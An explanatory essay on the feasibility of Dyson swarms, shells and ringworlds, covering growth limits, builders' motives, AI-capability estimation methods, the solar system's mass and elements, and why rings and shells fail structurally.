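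The claim that growth cannot continue forever does not by itself rule out a Dyson swarm. In the Mercury plan, growth stops when the planet's material runs out or the collectors surround the Sun. A limit twenty trillion times present energy use does not restrain anyone today. Doubters need to show that growth would reach some other limit long before that one.

There is a good case that a full swarm would take far longer or cannot be built, because the evidence for steady growth covers only a small part of the range required. Going from present human power use to the Sun's output means growing by thirteen powers of ten, and going from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm means nearly seventeen. Dyson put the world's energy supply in 1960 at about 10 trillion watts, and by 2019 people were using 18.5 trillion. That is close to the 1% a year he assumed, but it is only a quarter of one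 power of ten. His 1960 figure was too high, so actual growth was faster, but it was still less than one power of ten. Those sixty years of growth can't show what would happen over the next dozen powers of ten.

Optimists often cite living things as proof that rapid copying is possible, but living things also show how it usually stops. If a bacterium and its descendants divided every twenty minutes without interruption, they would outweigh Mercury in under two days. This has never happened, because bacteria run out of food or are poisoned by their own waste. In a litre of rich broth, though, a single cell can multiply to about a trillion before growth stops, so a trillionfold increase is not out of the question where someone has provided the right conditions.

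It is unclear whether machinery on Mercury could keep multiplying exponentially, as microbes do in a nutrient broth, or would run into the limits that stop such growth elsewhere. Conditions would also change as construction went on. Panels on open ground, a planet covered in machinery and a crowded swarm around the Sun would each face different shortages, so success at one stage is only weak evidence of success at the next. Skeptics would have a stronger argument if they could identify which resource would run out first, rather than warning about exponential growth in general. There is also no proper count of how often such long extrapolations fail.

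### What would it be for?

According to one viewer in an online discussion, the whole point of Collier's video lecture *Dyson Spheres Are a Joke* is that Dyson wrote his report as a joke mocking the early searches for alien radio signals, and that Dyson said so himself. Another participant, who had skimmed the transcript and was not persuaded, picked out three of Collier's questions: whether people would really get enormous amounts of energy from fusion only to use it to dismantle Jupiter, why they wouldn't use that energy to leave the solar system, and, if the result is a swarm, what anyone would do on all those satellites.

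Dyson may well have been amused by what became of his idea, but he took the physics seriously, and his calculations could still be correct even if the proposal were a joke. According to Wright, he returned to the idea in 1966 and argued that nothing in physics prevents building rigid structures in space up to a million kilometres across, or dismantling planets to supply material. In a 2003 interview recounted in Live Science's *'Dyson sphere' legacy*, he said the reason for his original report was that listening for radio works only if aliens want to talk, while silent ones would still give off heat.

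The question about fusion is a fair objection to Dyson's Jupiter scheme, because a builder who could already produce 10³⁷ joules would have little need of a star. It is a weaker objection to the Mercury plan, where the early collectors supply the power to build later ones. Armstrong and Sandberg did want their swarm for leaving the solar system, but their probes needed about six hours of the Sun's output. A partial swarm that caught a thousandth of the sunlight would gather that much in 250 days, so even this most ambitious purpose gives no reason to build a full swarm.

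Dyson's own reason for expecting such construction was "Malthusian pressures", the tendency of a population to grow until it uses up what is available. Such growth now looks doubtful for humans. According to a 2004 letter in Physics Today, world population was not growing exponentially at a steady rate, and growth in the United States without immigration was only about 0.54% a year and falling. But a stable population would not solve the problem of energy consumption, according to the same letter, so demand for power could keep rising without more people.

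Bradbury dropped the human inhabitants, arguing that the builders could be computing machines that need no gravity or living space. Collier's critic in the online discussion says much the same about an advanced AI. This answers the question about what to do on the satellites, although it leaves us guessing at the builders' motive, which we understood when they were human.

Becker objects to the motive partly on moral grounds. According to the political scientist Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, Becker thinks that dreams of limitless energy and resources let people wish away difficult problems, and that we see our real political choices only once we accept physical limits. Becker quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who fears that staying on Earth would mean "population control combined with energy rationing". Bezos treats growth into space as the only alternative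 to stagnation, but Becker does not accept that these are the only two choices.

That is a serious argument about what people should want, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a single builder with an unusual goal and the means to pursue it would be enough to prove it wrong.

### The missing estimate

Denain and Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on AI futurism, side with neither camp. They examine predictions like that of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. They identify two arguments behind such predictions. The first is that AI systems will rapidly get much better once AI automates AI research, which Denain and Ho consider quite plausible after studying the evidence. The second is that enough of these systems could then build almost anything in a couple of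 years. That would follow only if a shortage of very good workers is the main thing holding technology back, and hardly anyone has checked whether it is. They add that some technologies are much harder to develop than others, as a nuclear weapon is than an axe, yet few people try to work out how hard a Dyson sphere would be.

The proposal for filling this gap has three steps. First, a researcher picks a technology and defines it concretely, for example as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. Second, the researcher states assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. For example, the researcher might assume an AI that can replace any remote employee and runs on a single H100, a powerful computer chip. Third, the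 researcher estimates how long these workers would take or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho reply to the objection that people have already studied what AI could do by arguing that most existing work measures something else. Economists ask how AI would affect growth, but we could not infer from even a hundredfold rise in world output whether humans had reached the stars. Others point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Denain and Ho accept this as proof that physical things can double quickly, but they think it is a weak guide to what AI could do, since anyone can answer with a different comparison. Exploratory engineering comes closest to what they want, but it usually leaves out explicit assumptions about AI.

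Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such studies to tell us anything. In reply, the researchers cite Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites, and argue that futurists' forecasts have a better record than people assume. They also consider their own task easier than forecasting, because they ask whether a plausible route exists, not when someone will take it. That last argument does not cover forecasters who expect a swarm within decades, since they are predicting when it will happen.

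The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho suggest modelling something weaker, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

Even if the billion expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter AIs might find a method that they missed. Denain and Ho say only that such a finding would help to show what the disagreement is about. Estimates like Carrigan's have the same weakness, because even a careful calculation that one design takes a thousand years would not show that every design would take that long.

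The Mercury plan covers about half of what the three steps require. Armstrong and Sandberg define the swarm concretely and calculate how long it would take to build, but they assume full automation from the start and don't estimate how many AI workers it would take to develop that automation, or how long they would need.

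## Whether the solar system holds enough matter

The Jupiter-mass sphere in Carrigan's appendix and the foil swarm that Sandberg now prefers would catch the same sunlight, but the sphere needs nearly ten million times as much material. Whether a swarm would use up the planets or only an asteroid depends mainly on how heavy each square metre is. For a swarm that covers a sphere of radius R around the Sun,

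mass needed = areal density × 4πR².

### The mass budget

The sphere has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres at Mercury's distance from the Sun and 2.8 × 10²³ at Earth's. Multiplying each area by four different areal densities gives four possible masses for a full swarm at that distance.

| Areal density | What it represents | Mass at Mercury's distance | Mass at Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
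| 1,000 kg/m² | Habitats with walls like a building's | 4.2 × 10²⁵ kg (7 Earths) | 2.8 × 10²⁶ kg (47 Earths) |
| 4 kg/m² | Heavy collectors, as in the Mercury plan | 1.7 × 10²³ kg (half of Mercury) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ kg (3.4 Mercurys) |
| 10 g/m² | Metal film on light supports | 4.2 × 10²⁰ kg (18% of the asteroid belt) | 2.8 × 10²¹ kg (1.2 asteroid belts) |
| 1 g/m² | Foil near the limit set by light pressure | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ kg (2% of the asteroid belt) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ kg (12% of the asteroid belt) |

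A real swarm would need more than this, because collectors on separate orbits pass in front of one another. If they were scattered at random, catching 90% of the sunlight would take a total collector area 2.3 times that of the sphere, and catching 99% would take 4.6 times.

Dividing the mass of each possible source by the same areas shows how heavy the collectors could be if every kilogram were usable.

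| Source | Mass | Supply at Mercury's distance | Supply at Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 57 g/m² | 8.5 g/m² |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1.7 kg/m² | 260 g/m² |
| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10²³ kg | 2.8 kg/m² | 420 g/m² |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 7.8 kg/m² | 1.2 kg/m² |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 140 kg/m² | 21 kg/m² |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg | 45,000 kg/m² | 6,800 kg/m² |

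*Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva, 2018) calculates these masses from the belts' pull on planets and spacecraft, using more than 800,000 position measurements. The Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has almost 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. But it is about 44 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and moving material inwards along the path that uses the least energy takes around 50 years.

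Building a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun instead of Earth's cuts the mass needed by a factor of almost seven without losing any sunlight, but the swarm would be hotter. A full swarm would settle at about 360 °C there, by the same calculation that gives 121 °C at Earth's distance.

According to Sandberg, the inner planets, the Moon and the asteroids would together supply 42 kilograms per square metre if spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. Half of that is Earth, and most of the rest is Venus. Without those two planets, about 3.7 kilograms per square metre would remain, almost enough for the heavy collectors of the Mercury plan.

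Matter looks scarcest when the shell is assumed to have an everyday thickness. A shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). Loeb (2023), in *Interstellar Objects From Broken Dyson Spheres*, calculates that a centimetre-thick shell of solid iron would have about ten thousand times the mass of the asteroid belt. He gives the shell's mass as 2.3 Earths, but his formula comes to 3.7. A centimetre of iron has a mass of 79 kilograms per square metre, twenty times that of the Mercury plan's collectors, which were already heavy.

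Even those collectors have far more mass than their mirrors would need. Armstrong and Sandberg expected a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would have a mass of 8 grams per square metre if made of iron and under 3 if made of aluminium. The 10-gram row of the first table is therefore close to the mirror they had in mind, provided the supports are light, but it leaves little mass for engines or for the equipment that beams power to users.

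### How light a collector can be

The critical areal density for a Dyson bubble is also the lower limit for an orbiting collector, and a short calculation shows why it is the same at every distance. Consider a flat black sheet that faces the Sun at a distance r. Each square metre receives L / (4πr²) watts, where L is the solar luminosity. Light exerts a force equal to its power divided by the speed of light, c, so the outward push on each square metre is L / (4πr²c). The Sun's gravity pulls the same square metre inwards with a force of GMs / r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and s the sheet's areal density. The two forces balance when

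L / (4πr²c) = GMs / r².

Both sides contain r², so the distance cancels out:

s = L / (4πGMc).

Sunlight pushes a black sheet facing the Sun outward as strongly as gravity pulls it inward when the sheet has a mass of 0.77 grams per square metre. For a perfect mirror, the figure is 1.53 grams per square metre. A black sheet with less than 0.77 grams per square metre that keeps facing the Sun will leave the solar system, whatever its orbital speed.

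Sheets somewhat above the limit can orbit, but more slowly than a planet at the same distance. Loeb points out that light pressure has the same effect as reducing the Sun's mass. For a black collector of 10 grams per square metre, the Sun's effective pull is 8% weaker, so at Earth's distance an orbit takes about 15 days longer than Earth's. At 1 gram per square metre, the pull is less than a quarter of normal and an orbit takes two years.

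This also affects how a builder would launch foil collectors. If a factory on a circular orbit releases a black sheet of less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, facing the Sun, the sheet will escape. It starts at the factory's speed, which is too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it when sunlight is pushing it outward. The builder would have to slow the sheet down first or keep it edge-on to the Sun until it was moving slowly enough.

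The film itself can be far lighter than the limit, which applies to the whole collector, including its engines, wiring and radiators. McInnes mentions that holes smaller than the wavelength of light could make the film lighter still while keeping it reflective. A builder could also tether a very light sheet to something heavier.

Shade also lowers the areal density at which a reflector can hover. In McInnes's dense bubble, the inner reflectors dim the light that reaches the outer ones, and a reflector that receives half the usual light must have half the usual areal density. McInnes also calculated that a very large mirror with most of its mass in a ring at the edge hovers at about 2.65 grams per square metre at the closest distance where it is stable. The figures of 0.77 and 1.53 grams per square metre apply to small collectors in full sunlight.

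Collectors for microwaves can be much lighter than those for sunlight. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, a study of civilisations that would use the energy of whole galaxies, calculates that a cloud of fine metal wires could absorb microwaves with only a few milligrams of metal per square metre. Each wire acts as an antenna, catching radiation over an area much larger than itself. This doesn't work for sunlight, whose wavelengths are far shorter, so such a cloud could not replace a swarm's collectors.

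If its small black collectors are as light as the limit allows, a full swarm at Earth's distance has a mass of about 2.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, the same as a complete Dyson bubble. If the machinery can run at 1,000 kelvin and the swarm is as small as its cooling allows, the minimum falls to about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, the mass of a rocky asteroid roughly 160 kilometres across. The solar system clearly contains enough mass for such a swarm, though whether collectors that light could do anything useful is an engineering question.

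### Habitats and ringworlds

Habitats need far more material than energy collectors do. Lacki estimates that a full swarm of habitats around the Sun, with an areal density like that of a building's wall, would need 60 Earth masses. His figure implies a sphere slightly larger than Earth's orbit, since one at Earth's distance would need 47 Earth masses at the same density.

Dyson's sphere and Lacki's habitats both probably need more matter than the planets can supply. Sandberg's estimates of the elements heavier than helium in each planet add up to about 30 Earth masses. Spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, that is roughly 600 kilograms per square metre, a little over half of what Lacki's habitats require. At twice that distance, where Dyson put his layer of two tonnes per square metre, it is about 160 kilograms per square metre. Builders would therefore lack the matter for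 Dyson's sphere unless they could use hydrogen and helium or convert them into heavier elements.

This result is weaker than it looks because Sandberg's figures for the giant planets are rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also applies only to a swarm that covers the whole sphere with habitats. If habitats covered 1% of the sphere at Earth's distance, they would need half an Earth mass. Sandberg suggests a similar design, with most of the mass in habitats and most of the area in thin sails and receivers.

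Habitats need more matter around brighter stars, because the area that stays at a comfortable temperature grows in proportion to the star's luminosity. Lacki calculates that a habitable swarm around a red giant with the Sun's mass could need up to a thousand Jupiters of matter, about as much as the star contains. The builders might have to strip material from the star and fuse its hydrogen into heavier elements in reactors as big as small stars. Lacki adds that all these difficulties come from assuming that people would live in the swarm. If the builders only wanted energy, they could use something like thin solar panels.

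The Jupiter figure has nevertheless become standard. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), which discusses searching lunar soil for tiny grains left by past civilisations, cites Dyson and puts the mass of a full swarm at about one Jupiter mass. A foil swarm would contain only about a ten-millionth as much material that could become grains. Finding a swarm would not show which figure is right, because astronomers could infer almost nothing about its mass from its waste heat.

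Niven's ringworld is heavier than any of these swarms around the Sun. Its area is about 1.5 × 10²¹ square metres, and Sandberg assumes at least a kilometre of surface material with roughly Earth's density. If that means ordinary rock, at 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the ring's mass is 4.5 × 10²⁷ kilograms, more than twice Jupiter's. If it means Earth's average density, which includes the iron core, the mass is more than four times Jupiter's. The ring would intercept only about 0.5% of the sunlight.

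The solar system has far less rock and metal than that. Sandberg's 30 Earth masses would give the ring a layer about 40 metres thick, which is still deep enough for soil, lakes and foundations. A narrower ring could be thicker. Lack of matter therefore rules out the ring as Niven described it, but not every ring at Earth's distance from the Sun.

### What the planets contain

The two largest planets consist mostly of hydrogen and helium, which are of little use for building mirrors. Sandberg puts the usable part of Jupiter at about 10 Earth masses and that of Saturn at about 3. Uranus and Neptune are much smaller but contain a higher proportion of rock and ice, and he expects the two to supply about 16 Earth masses in total. Much of this is ice, so the amount of rock and metal is lower than his totals.

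However, even a small fraction of Jupiter is a lot of material. According to Lacki, gas with the Sun's composition is 0.12% iron and 0.22% carbon by mass. If Jupiter had the same proportions, it would contain about seven Mercury masses of iron and thirteen of carbon. A builder might have to process more than 800 kilograms of gas for each kilogram of iron, and would also need energy to lift the material out of Jupiter's gravity. A rocky planet is therefore a much better place to start.

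According to *No exotic matter in asteroids*, the planets have roughly the same proportions of elements as the Sun and the most primitive meteorites, apart from volatile elements such as hydrogen and nitrogen, which mostly stay in gases. Lacki's list is therefore a rough guide to what a builder would find on almost any rocky body. For every tonne of iron, it gives about 500 kilograms of magnesium, 60 of nickel and 40 of aluminium, but only 600 grams of copper.

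When a planet or large asteroid melts, its iron sinks to the centre. Mercury is about 70% metal, but *A diamond layer in Mercury's deep interior* reports less than 3% iron by weight at the surface, along with more than 4% sulphur and dark regions that seem rich in carbon. Almost all the metal that makes Mercury attractive lies beneath the rock, so the first collectors might have to contain less iron, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest.

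With lightweight collectors, the builder might never need Mercury's core. A full swarm at Mercury's distance with 10 grams per square metre has a mass of 4.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms. If half of the excavated rock were usable, removing about the top 4 kilometres of the planet would supply that much. The mirrors would have to be made of aluminium, magnesium or other elements from the rock instead of iron. With collectors of 4 kilograms per square metre, the rocky part of Mercury would run out well before the swarm was complete, and the builder would have to dig into the core.

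### Silicon, silver and copper

A mirror can use any of several common metals, but only certain materials turn light into electricity efficiently in a solar cell. Silicon is the obvious choice, as it is far more abundant in the universe than the other elements used in solar cells. *Natural and Artificial Spectral Edges in Exoplanets* (2017) gives that abundance as the main reason to expect other civilisations to use silicon for very large solar arrays.

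Peters (2025) calculated in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that a partial swarm would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. Its collectors would cover 22% of a sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun and deliver 4% of the Sun's output as electricity. At that distance, they would stay cool enough to work well and would warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Peters told pv magazine that he had looked into the solar system's materials and found that there would be enough.

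He is right about the total, but not every planet could supply enough silicon. The silicon needed would have more mass than all of Mercury's rock, and only part of that rock is silicon. Rock is typically about a fifth silicon by weight, so the builder would have to process about as much rock as Mars contains.

Peters's figures work out at 0.46 kilograms of silicon per square metre of collector, a layer 0.2 millimetres thick. Cells can be thinner. A study that the Space Studies Institute received in 1985 describes solar power satellites for Earth that could be built from lunar material. Their silicon panels have a mass of 0.43 kilograms per square metre, but the cells are about 0.05 millimetres thick and account for only about a quarter of that mass. A cover plate and a backing sheet make up two thirds. Covering the whole sphere with these panels would take 1.6 Moon masses at Earth's distance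 from the Sun, or a quarter of the Moon's mass at Mercury's distance, if the panels could withstand the heat there.

The study also shows how a builder can match a design to the local rock. It considers silicon cells, gallium arsenide cells with concentrating mirrors, and heat engines. It leaves out thermionic converters, which produce electricity from electrons that boil off hot metal, partly because they would need a lot of material that the Moon lacks.

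Present-day solar cells also contain scarce metals. IEA PVPS (2026), the International Energy Agency's programme on solar power, projects that from 2025 to 2050 the world's solar industry will need 60 to 120 million tonnes of solar-grade silicon, 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of silver, and 60,000 to 160,000 tonnes of indium. That is about one kilogram of silver for every 600 kilograms of silicon.

At this ratio, Peters's swarm would need about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms of silver. If the inner planets have the same concentration of silver as primitive meteorites, about 0.2 parts per million, they hold roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms in total, about a ninetieth of what the swarm needs. Silver shortages on Earth usually occur because mines can't expand fast enough at an acceptable price, but a builder who covered a large part of the sky with today's panels would run out of silver itself.

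But solar cells don't have to contain silver. Manufacturers use it for the thin metal lines that carry current off the cell, and copper can replace it. IEA PVPS says its silver projection depends strongly on how quickly manufacturers switch to copper. The indium projection likewise depends on how many manufacturers choose cells with a transparent coating of indium tin oxide, which other silicon cells don't need.

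Switching to copper would replace one shortage with another, since IEA PVPS already considers copper potentially the biggest supply bottleneck for solar power on Earth. Aluminium would suit a swarm better. It is about sixty times as abundant as copper by Lacki's figures, and an aluminium wire carries about twice as much current as a copper wire of the same mass and length. In Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview about self-replicating industry, the physicist Damon Binder argues that scarcity of raw materials isn't a hard barrier to growth. Substitutions like these support his argument, although each one takes time to develop and may make the collectors less efficient.

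Mirrors can reduce the need for scarce elements even where no substitute exists. If they concentrate sunlight a thousandfold, each thousand square metres of mirror needs only one square metre of solar cells. Peters's swarm would then need about a tenth of the inner planets' silver, even with today's cells. Heat engines at the focus would need no solar cells, though engines that run very hot may need scarce metals in their alloys. Either way, the equipment at the focus would have to shed far more heat per square metre than an ordinary panel in the same orbit.

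## Whether a solid ring or shell could hold together and stay in place

There is too little rock to build a ringworld as wide as Niven's, but enough for a narrower one. A narrower ring would still have to stay centred on the Sun and avoid being torn apart by its own spin. A solid shell would also have to stay centred, and would have to avoid being crushed by the Sun's gravity.

### The tension in a spinning ring

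Anything that moves in a circle needs a force towards the centre. Each short piece of a spinning ring gets that force from its two neighbours, which pull on its ends. Because the ring curves, the two pulls are not exactly opposite, and together they draw the piece inwards.

Consider a piece that covers a small angle θ of a ring with radius R, cross-section A, density ρ and speed v. Its mass is ρARθ, so keeping it on its circle takes a force of ρAθv². If the stress in the ring is S, each neighbour pulls with a force of SA, and the inward part of the two pulls together is SAθ. These forces are equal when

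S = ρv².

The cross-section cancels out, so a thicker ring is no safer. Extra material adds strength but also mass that the ring has to hold in. Whether the ring holds together therefore depends on its specific strength, S/ρ, which must be at least v².

The artificial gravity on the inner surface is g = v²/R, so the required specific strength also equals gR. To produce Earth's gravity at Earth's distance from the Sun, the ring must rotate at about 1,200 kilometres per second, and its material needs a specific strength of about 1.5 × 10¹² joules per kilogram. The Sun's gravity supplies less than a thousandth of the force needed to hold the ring in.

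Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is among the strongest materials measured. Its specific strength is at most about 6 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, about 25,000 times less than a ring at Earth's distance from the Sun would need to produce Earth's gravity by spinning. A graphene ring at that distance would break if it turned about one kilometre per second faster than Earth orbits, and its artificial gravity at that speed would be less than a twenty-thousandth of Earth's.

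*Exploring the Dyson Ring* (Raval and Srikanth, 2024) models a ring as thick as the Earth, with about a seventh of the Sun's mass. It uses graphene's density because graphene is light and strong. The paper concludes that its results support such a ring as a future home, but it studied only the ring's motion and the orbits of satellites around it, and did not check whether graphene could survive the spin.

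### Why better materials would not close the gap

Specific strength has the same units as energy per kilogram, so the strength a ringworld needs can be roughly compared with the energy of chemical bonds. Separating a kilogram of solid carbon into individual atoms takes about 6 × 10⁷ joules. A kilogram of ringworld moving at 1,200 kilometres per second has a kinetic energy of about 7 × 10¹¹ joules, some 12,000 times as much. No arrangement of chemical bonds would be strong enough to hold the ring together at that speed.

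A more careful limit comes from the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in stiffer and lighter materials, and the square of its speed is roughly stiffness divided by density. Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2020), in *Speed of sound from fundamental physical constants*, estimated the highest speed possible in ordinary solids and liquids. Stiffness depends on the energy of the bonds between atoms and on how closely the atoms pack together. When they divided by density, the spacing cancelled out and left

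speed of sound ≈ √(E/m),

where E is the bond energy and m the mass of an atom. Basic constants of physics set the scale of E, and the lightest atom is hydrogen. The result is about 36 kilometres per second, twice the speed of sound in diamond. All 133 solids and liquids that they compared with the formula fall below this limit.

Squaring 36 kilometres per second gives a maximum stiffness per density of about 1.3 × 10⁹ joules per kilogram. Materials break well before the stress on them equals their stiffness. According to Shi and Singh (2016), in *Ideal strength of two-dimensional stanene may reach or exceed Griffith strength estimate*, the best-known upper limit for strength in tension is about a ninth of stiffness. They calculated that stanene, a sheet of tin atoms, could reach 1/7.4 of its stiffness. Even at that ratio, a material with the maximum stiffness per density would have a strength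 per density of only about 1.8 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, and a ringworld needs more than 8,000 times as much.

This limit is approximate, because Trachenko and colleagues left out a numerical factor that varies between materials. It is also generous, because it assumes solid metallic hydrogen, which exists only under enormous pressure. An error of a few times would not close a gap of several thousand times.

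Calculations for carbyne, a chain of single carbon atoms, show little room for improvement over existing materials. *Relation between the strength and dimensionality of defect-free carbon crystals* (2015) proposes carbyne as the upper limit of strength, because an atom with fewer neighbours forms a stronger bond with each. It cites figures of about 2,000 to 2,500 gigapascals, but these depend on how thick one takes the chain to be. Specific strength avoids this difficulty because it uses the chain's mass instead. *Carbyne from first principles* (2013) puts it at 6.0 to 7.5 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, less than twice the 4.7 to 5.5 × 10⁷ it gives for graphene, which we already have.

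Relativity sets a much higher limit. Brown (2012), in *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes*, explains that the tension in a rope can't exceed its mass per unit length times the speed of light squared. This limit, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, is about 60,000 times what a ringworld needs. Brown's examples of things that reach it include electric field lines and cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. No known law forbids Niven's invented material, but nobody could make it from atoms.

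### The largest ring that could spin at Earth gravity

The same formula gives the maximum radius of a ring, which is the material's specific strength divided by gravity. That is about 6,000 kilometres for graphene, a little less than the Earth's radius, and at most about 7,700 kilometres for carbyne. A real ring would have to be smaller because it would need a safety margin and would carry soil, air, buildings and people. If the load-bearing structure were a third of the total mass, the maximum radius would fall to a third of these values.

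Several published designs are well within this limit. A 1977 NASA study described the Stanford torus, a wheel-shaped habitat for about 10,000 people. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed larger rotating cylinders, and the engineer Forrest Bishop proposed a ring of carbon nanotubes, open to space, with high walls to keep the air in. The Orbitals in Iain M. Banks's novels are much bigger. They turn once a day so that their spin provides both gravity and a day-night cycle, which fixes their radius at about 1.9 million kilometres.

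| Structure | Radius | Specific strength needed | Compared with graphene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford torus | 0.9 km | 9 × 10³ J/kg | Less than a six-thousandth |
| O'Neill cylinder | 3.2 km | 3 × 10⁴ J/kg | About a two-thousandth |
| Bishop ring | 1,000 km | 1 × 10⁷ J/kg | About a sixth |
| Banks Orbital | 1.9 million km | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ J/kg | 300 times |
| Niven's ringworld | 150 million km | 1.5 × 10¹² J/kg | 25,000 times |

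A builder who wanted something larger would need another way to hold the ring together. Rippert (2014), in *Stable Orbits of Rigid, Rotating, Precessing, Massive Rings*, considers a spinning, inhabited ring connected by magnetic bearings to a heavier ring that doesn't spin, so that the stationary ring shares the tension. In his ringworld example, the spinning part has only 1.7% of the total mass. His formula for the stress then gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ joules per kilogram, a large improvement but still over 400 times what graphene can bear.

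More stationary mass would reduce the tension further. At Earth's distance, the Sun's pull on stationary material is about 1/1,650 as strong as gravity at Earth's surface. If the stationary part had about 1,650 times the mass of the spinning part, it would press inwards as hard as the spinning part pressed outwards, and neither would need much strength along its length. For a spinning floor 1,000 kilometres wide with a mass of one tonne per square metre, the stationary part would need about a quarter of Earth's mass.

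The limit on chemical bonds therefore rules out a ringworld that relies on its own tension, the kind Niven described, but not every ring with Earth gravity around the Sun. The difficulty would then lie in the bearings, whose surfaces would pass each other at 1,200 kilometres per second around a circle of 940 million kilometres, and in keeping the whole structure in place.

### Why a shell would buckle

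A shell that doesn't spin has to resist the Sun's gravity by its own stiffness, as a dome does. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) derives the stress by considering a small round cap cut from the shell. The star pulls the cap inwards, and the surrounding material pushes back around its edge. For a cap of angular radius θ on a shell of radius r, thickness t and density ρ, the forces balance when

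(GM/r²) × πr²θ²tρ = 2πrθ × St × θ,

where M is the star's mass and S the compressive stress. This simplifies to

S = GMρ / (2r).

The shell's thickness cancels out again. At Earth's distance from the Sun, S/ρ is about 4.4 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, around eight times graphene's specific strength in tension. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (Loeb and McInnes, 2025) makes the same comparison and also finds a gap of about a factor of ten. The shell needs over 3,000 times less strength than the ringworld because it only has to resist the Sun's pull, which is weak at that distance. A shell with eight times the radius would, in theory, keep the stress within graphene's limit.

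However, thin structures under compression usually fail by buckling before the material itself gives way. If you press on the ends of a plastic ruler, it bows sideways long before you can crush it. According to *A numerical study on the buckling of near-perfect spherical shells* (2024), engineers still measure spherical shells against a formula that Zoelly derived in 1915 for the pressure at which a perfect one buckles. In its standard form, that pressure is about

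1.2 × E × (t/r)²,

where E is now the material's stiffness. The Sun's gravity presses on each square metre of the shell with a force of GMρt/r². The shell escapes buckling only if this is below Zoelly's value, which means that

E/ρ > 0.8 × GM/t.

The required thickness does not depend on the shell's radius, so a larger shell is no better. A graphene shell, with a stiffness per density of 4.5 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, would have to be about 240 million kilometres thick, more than Earth's distance from the Sun. A shell one kilometre thick would need a material so stiff that sound travelled through it faster than light, which relativity forbids.

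Building the shell as two thin skins joined by struts would save material, but the gap between the skins would have to be about as wide as Earth's distance from the Sun. Small flaws in shape also make real shells buckle below Zoelly's pressure. Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020) does not call a single solid sphere literally impossible, but finds no mechanical advantage in it over a swarm.

McInnes suggests that an active shell might avoid buckling. Sensors would detect each bulge as it formed, and machinery in the shell would push it back. The control signals would arrive in time, because light travels the distance from the Sun to Earth in about eight minutes, while a deformation moving at the speed of sound in graphene would take more than two months. But preventing buckling would not reduce the compression, which would still be eight times too high for graphene.

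Sunlight could support part of the shell's weight if the shell were thin enough. For graphene to withstand the remaining stress, a black shell would need a mass of less than about 0.9 grams per square metre, only slightly above the mass per area at which light would support it completely. The shell would then be almost a Dyson bubble, and the builder would gain little by joining the pieces together.

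### Why a ring falls off centre

Even a ring made of a strong enough material would not stay around its star by itself. Mathematicians knew this long before anyone imagined a ringworld. In *On the Stability of the Motion of Saturn's Rings*, which won Cambridge University's Adams Prize for 1856, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked how the planet's rings could last, and credited Pierre-Simon Laplace with proving that a uniform solid ring could not last.

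If a solid ring shifts slightly to one side, one edge moves closer to the star. Two narrow wedges of equal angle, drawn from the star in opposite directions, each contain a length of ring proportional to its distance from the star. The pull on each kilogram falls with the square of that distance, so the nearer section has less mass but feels a stronger total pull. The star draws that side closer, which strengthens the pull further, until the ring hits the star.

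According to McInnes, any sideways displacement of a ring at Earth's distance from the Sun doubles about every 57 days, so a ring that starts one kilometre off centre would strike the Sun in a little over four years. Spinning the ring about its own axis doesn't help, because a uniform ring's mass distribution stays the same as it turns. Displacements perpendicular to the plane of the ring are harmless, since gravity pulls the ring back and it bobs up and down about once a year.

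Laplace inferred that Saturn's rings must be irregular solids, and Maxwell calculated how irregular they would have to be. He found that a ring with a weight attached at one point could be stable only if the weight had between 81.6% and 82.8% of the total mass. A ring that grew smoothly thicker towards one side could not be stable. In an 1859 abstract of Maxwell's essay, the Astronomer Royal concluded that rigid rings are possible in general, but that Saturn's can't be rigid. Maxwell also argued that an iron ring of that size would be "not only plastic but semifluid" under the forces on it, and concluded that Saturn's rings must consist of many separate particles.

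The weighted ring would not work as a ringworld. It has to rotate once in the time a planet at the same distance would take to orbit the star, so its inhabitants would be almost weightless.

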